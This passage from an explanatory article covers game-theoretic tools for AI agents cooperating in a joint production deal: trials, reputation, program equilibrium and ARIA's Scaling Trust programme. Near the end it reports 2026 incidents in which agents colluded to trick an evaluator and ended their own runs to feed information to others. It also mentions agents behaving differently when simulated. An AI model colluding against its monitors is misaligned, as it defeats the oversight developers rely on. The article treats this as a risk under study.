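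A small trial can also provide information. Suppose the companies first try a run at a tenth of the full size, with payoffs of 1, 0.4 and 0. If a maxmin agent considers only the trial's payoffs, it needs the same probability of cooperation as before, because dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold. But it may accept the trial for what it will learn.

If each partner either always cooperates or never does, the retailer's agent can play Stag in the trial and repeat it at full size only if its partner cooperated. It then earns 1 + 10 = 11 with a willing partner and 0 + 4 = 4 with an unwilling one, while playing Hare both times earns 4.4. The trial is therefore worthwhile if 4 + 7L ≥ 4.4, where L is the lowest possible share of willing partners, so L must be at least 0.057. Shrinking the trial to a hundredth of the full size lowers this threshold to about 0.007. A maxmin agent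 that cannot rule out that all partners are unwilling will still refuse a trial of any size, because its L is zero.

A partner that behaves well only until the stakes rise will pass every trial, so passing is no evidence of how it will behave in the full-sized run. For that run, the retailer's agent again needs a probability of 0.4.

The prospect of more business may still deter such a partner. Suppose the manufacturer can earn 13 by stranding the retailer in a full-sized run, but the retailer would then never deal with it again. By cheating, the manufacturer gains 3 immediately but loses 6 in every later run of the same size. If all payoffs grow in proportion to the size of the run, it has no reason to cheat as long as it expects at least one more run that is at least half as large. The companies can therefore double or halve the stakes from one run to the next, but future business can't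 deter cheating in the final run, so that run should be small.

A record of past cooperation can narrow the set quickly. Suppose the retailer's agent thinks the probability that its partner has the long-term objective is at least 1%. The lowest probability of cooperation is then about 0.31. Each success is three times as likely under the long-term objective as under the short-term one, so three successes in a row raise the lowest probability to 0.43. If the agent can't rule out that the long-term objective has a probability of zero, the lowest probability stays at 0.3 after any number of successes. (Infra-Bayesian haggling avoids this by trying out promising hypotheses first.)

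*Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reputation works only if players are patient and can monitor behaviour accurately. Wyse and colleagues add that AI agents may lack stable reputations, since people can start and stop them at will. A manufacturer could replace an agent with a bad record, or build a good record and then change the agent's prompt. Attaching the record to the company instead of the agent would make the first tactic harder, but would do less to prevent the second.

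### Commitments that depend on the partner's

An agent can commit to cooperate only if its partner makes the same commitment, so it doesn't have to predict what its partner will do. Each agent can sign an instruction to prepare for the joint run, and a shared program carries out the instructions only if both sign, so neither agent cooperates alone. An agent that signs gets 10 if its partner also signs and 4 if it doesn't. Refusing to sign also guarantees 4, so a maxmin agent that knows nothing about its partner is indifferent between signing and refusing. Nehama's rule, MINthenMAX, breaks this tie in favour of signing.

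This works best for actions that software can complete at once, such as payments. The manufacturer has to keep its line free for weeks, and its staff could still give the line to another customer after the program had carried out both instructions.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz extended the idea to games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate this with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program, because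 the other player's CliqueBot would then defect.

In the joint production run, such a program would earn 10 with an identical partner and at least 4 with any other, since it would play Hare with any partner that isn't identical. But it is fragile, because one extra space in an otherwise identical partner's code would make it play Hare.

DupocBot, which stands for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is less sensitive to wording. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only after proving that the other will.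 Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized such results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

Caspar Oesterheld's robust version of program equilibrium (2019) uses simulation instead of proof. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner responds to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.01, this takes 100 steps on average. The programs can cooperate even if they are written differently.

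In the joint run, this flexibility slightly lowers the guaranteed payoff. Against a partner that always plays Hare, the program plays Stag one time in a hundred and earns 3.96 on average. A partner that plays Stag at random about a fifth of the time can lower this average to about 3.58, because its real move may differ from its simulated one. If these are the worst partners it could meet, a maxmin agent should use the program only if at least 6.5% of partners have a compatible program. A partner that can tell the simulation from the real game could lower the payoff further by playing Stag in the simulation and Hare in the real game.

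### What reading the code does not establish

These programs verify a decision procedure rather than a goal, which may be enough for a single joint run. A manufacturer with any objective could submit a program that provably plays Stag, and the retailer would be safe as long as that program controlled the production line. The manufacturer's goals matter again if its staff can override the program or if something happens that the code doesn't cover.

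There are also practical obstacles. *Conditional Recall* notes that outsiders may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that its owner may change it afterwards. Nobody can yet prove how a language model with billions of parameters will act in every situation.

Each agent can write a short program for the deal and exchange it with its partner, while keeping its own weights and prompt private. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested models in games of this kind and found that they wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that program equilibrium in its original form faces serious practical hurdles, and uses language models as approximate interpreters of a partner's policy. This check is also imperfect, because a model can misread a policy, especially one written to mislead.

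Incomplete information about a partner's program can also support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs their partner might be running. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread. Because each program receives a single distribution, the model includes risk but not ambiguity.

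Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Developers often rely on AI agents to challenge or monitor one another, and agents that can verify each other's intentions may collude. They cite the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A tool that helped the retailer and the manufacturer cooperate would also help agents collude when they were supposed to check each other's work.

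### Partners that are copies

The retailer's agent may know that its partner is a copy of itself, with the same instructions and information. If the two are certain to choose the same action, only mutual Stag and mutual Hare remain possible. Stag then yields 10 and Hare yields 4, so a maxmin agent plays Stag even without an estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate.

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, apply similar reasoning to symmetric games in general. They argue that equally rational players in the same position will adopt the same strategy, and that each should take this into account when choosing. The strategy may involve chance, so the players' actions can still differ. If both play Stag with probability p in the joint run, each has an expected payoff of

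10p² - 4p + 4

If both players choose Stag with the same probability p, their expected payoff is highest at p = 1, so both play Stag. At p = 0.2 it is only 3.6, less than Hare guarantees, because players who randomise separately often choose different actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing, Sasidevan and Sinha's players always cooperate if the payoff from defecting against a cooperator is at most twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. If the payoff from defecting is higher than that, they cooperate only some of the time.

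Game theorists disagree about whether an agent may reason this way. Sasidevan and Sinha report that Ken Binmore objected to earlier versions of the argument because they exclude every outcome in which the players act differently, which turns two individual decisions into a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their version keeps all the outcomes, since players who randomise can end up acting differently. But their version still assumes that a player who changes strategy can count on the other to make the same change.

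The disagreement is partly about causation. One view is that because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, the agent should estimate how likely the copy is to play Stag and treat that probability as independent of its own choice. If it has no idea how likely that is, maxmin leads it to play Hare. The opposing view is that the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, so the agent should use the probability that the copy plays Stag given that the agent does. Stag is then worthwhile if that probability is at least 0.4.

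This disagreement matters less in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that accepts the symmetry argument gives up what it could gain by defecting against its copy. In the Stag Hunt, neither copy could gain by abandoning mutual Stag, so an agent that rejects the argument could still play Stag if it expected its copy to do so. But knowing that they are copies would not give it that expectation, because copies could also both play Hare.

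Exact copies will be rare in business, because even companies that use the same model would give it different prompts and roles. A hostile partner could also claim to be a copy, so the agent would need reliable evidence of which model and prompt its partner was running. The agent would again rely on inspection, but only to check that the two systems match, not to interpret their goals.

### What researchers have built and what they plan

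The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, supports work on several of these measures. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a programme to help agents find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements securely. ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem from alignment, which it defines as keeping agents faithful to their users' preferences, and aims to make progress even with "misaligned" agents. It is interested in agents that can read and simulate each other's code, or bind themselves to a future action, for instance by giving up some of their options.

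ARIA considers secure hardware practical for low-stakes deals today. Advanced cryptography offers stronger guarantees but is still too slow or expensive for many uses. Neither can show by itself that a factory has kept a production line free, so the programme also funds research into verifying physical events.

ARIA lists fourteen short exploratory projects that ran between December 2025 and February 2026. In an interview about one of them, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says that his team got two language-model agents to negotiate contracts and enforce them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. He gives no figures for how often this worked. He next aims to extend the approach to as many as a thousand agents.

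Much of the rest is at an earlier stage. The programme has nearly £50 million. In its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), ARIA planned for four to six teams to build open-source tools, and for three research centres and four to twelve further teams to work on theory. ARIA has since selected projects from its earlier calls and is still accepting applications.

The programme's main test, the Arena, does not exist yet. ARIA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027, and has published an initial specification. The Arena will be a physical site in Britain where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them.

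ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete tasks and how well they respect their users' security policies. An agent that turned down every joint venture might score well on security and badly on tasks, so the scores could help measure how much caution reduces task performance. Researchers could not tell from the scores why an agent had turned a venture down. ARIA removed game theory from its core research agenda in February 2026, although it still accepts open-ended proposals outside that agenda.
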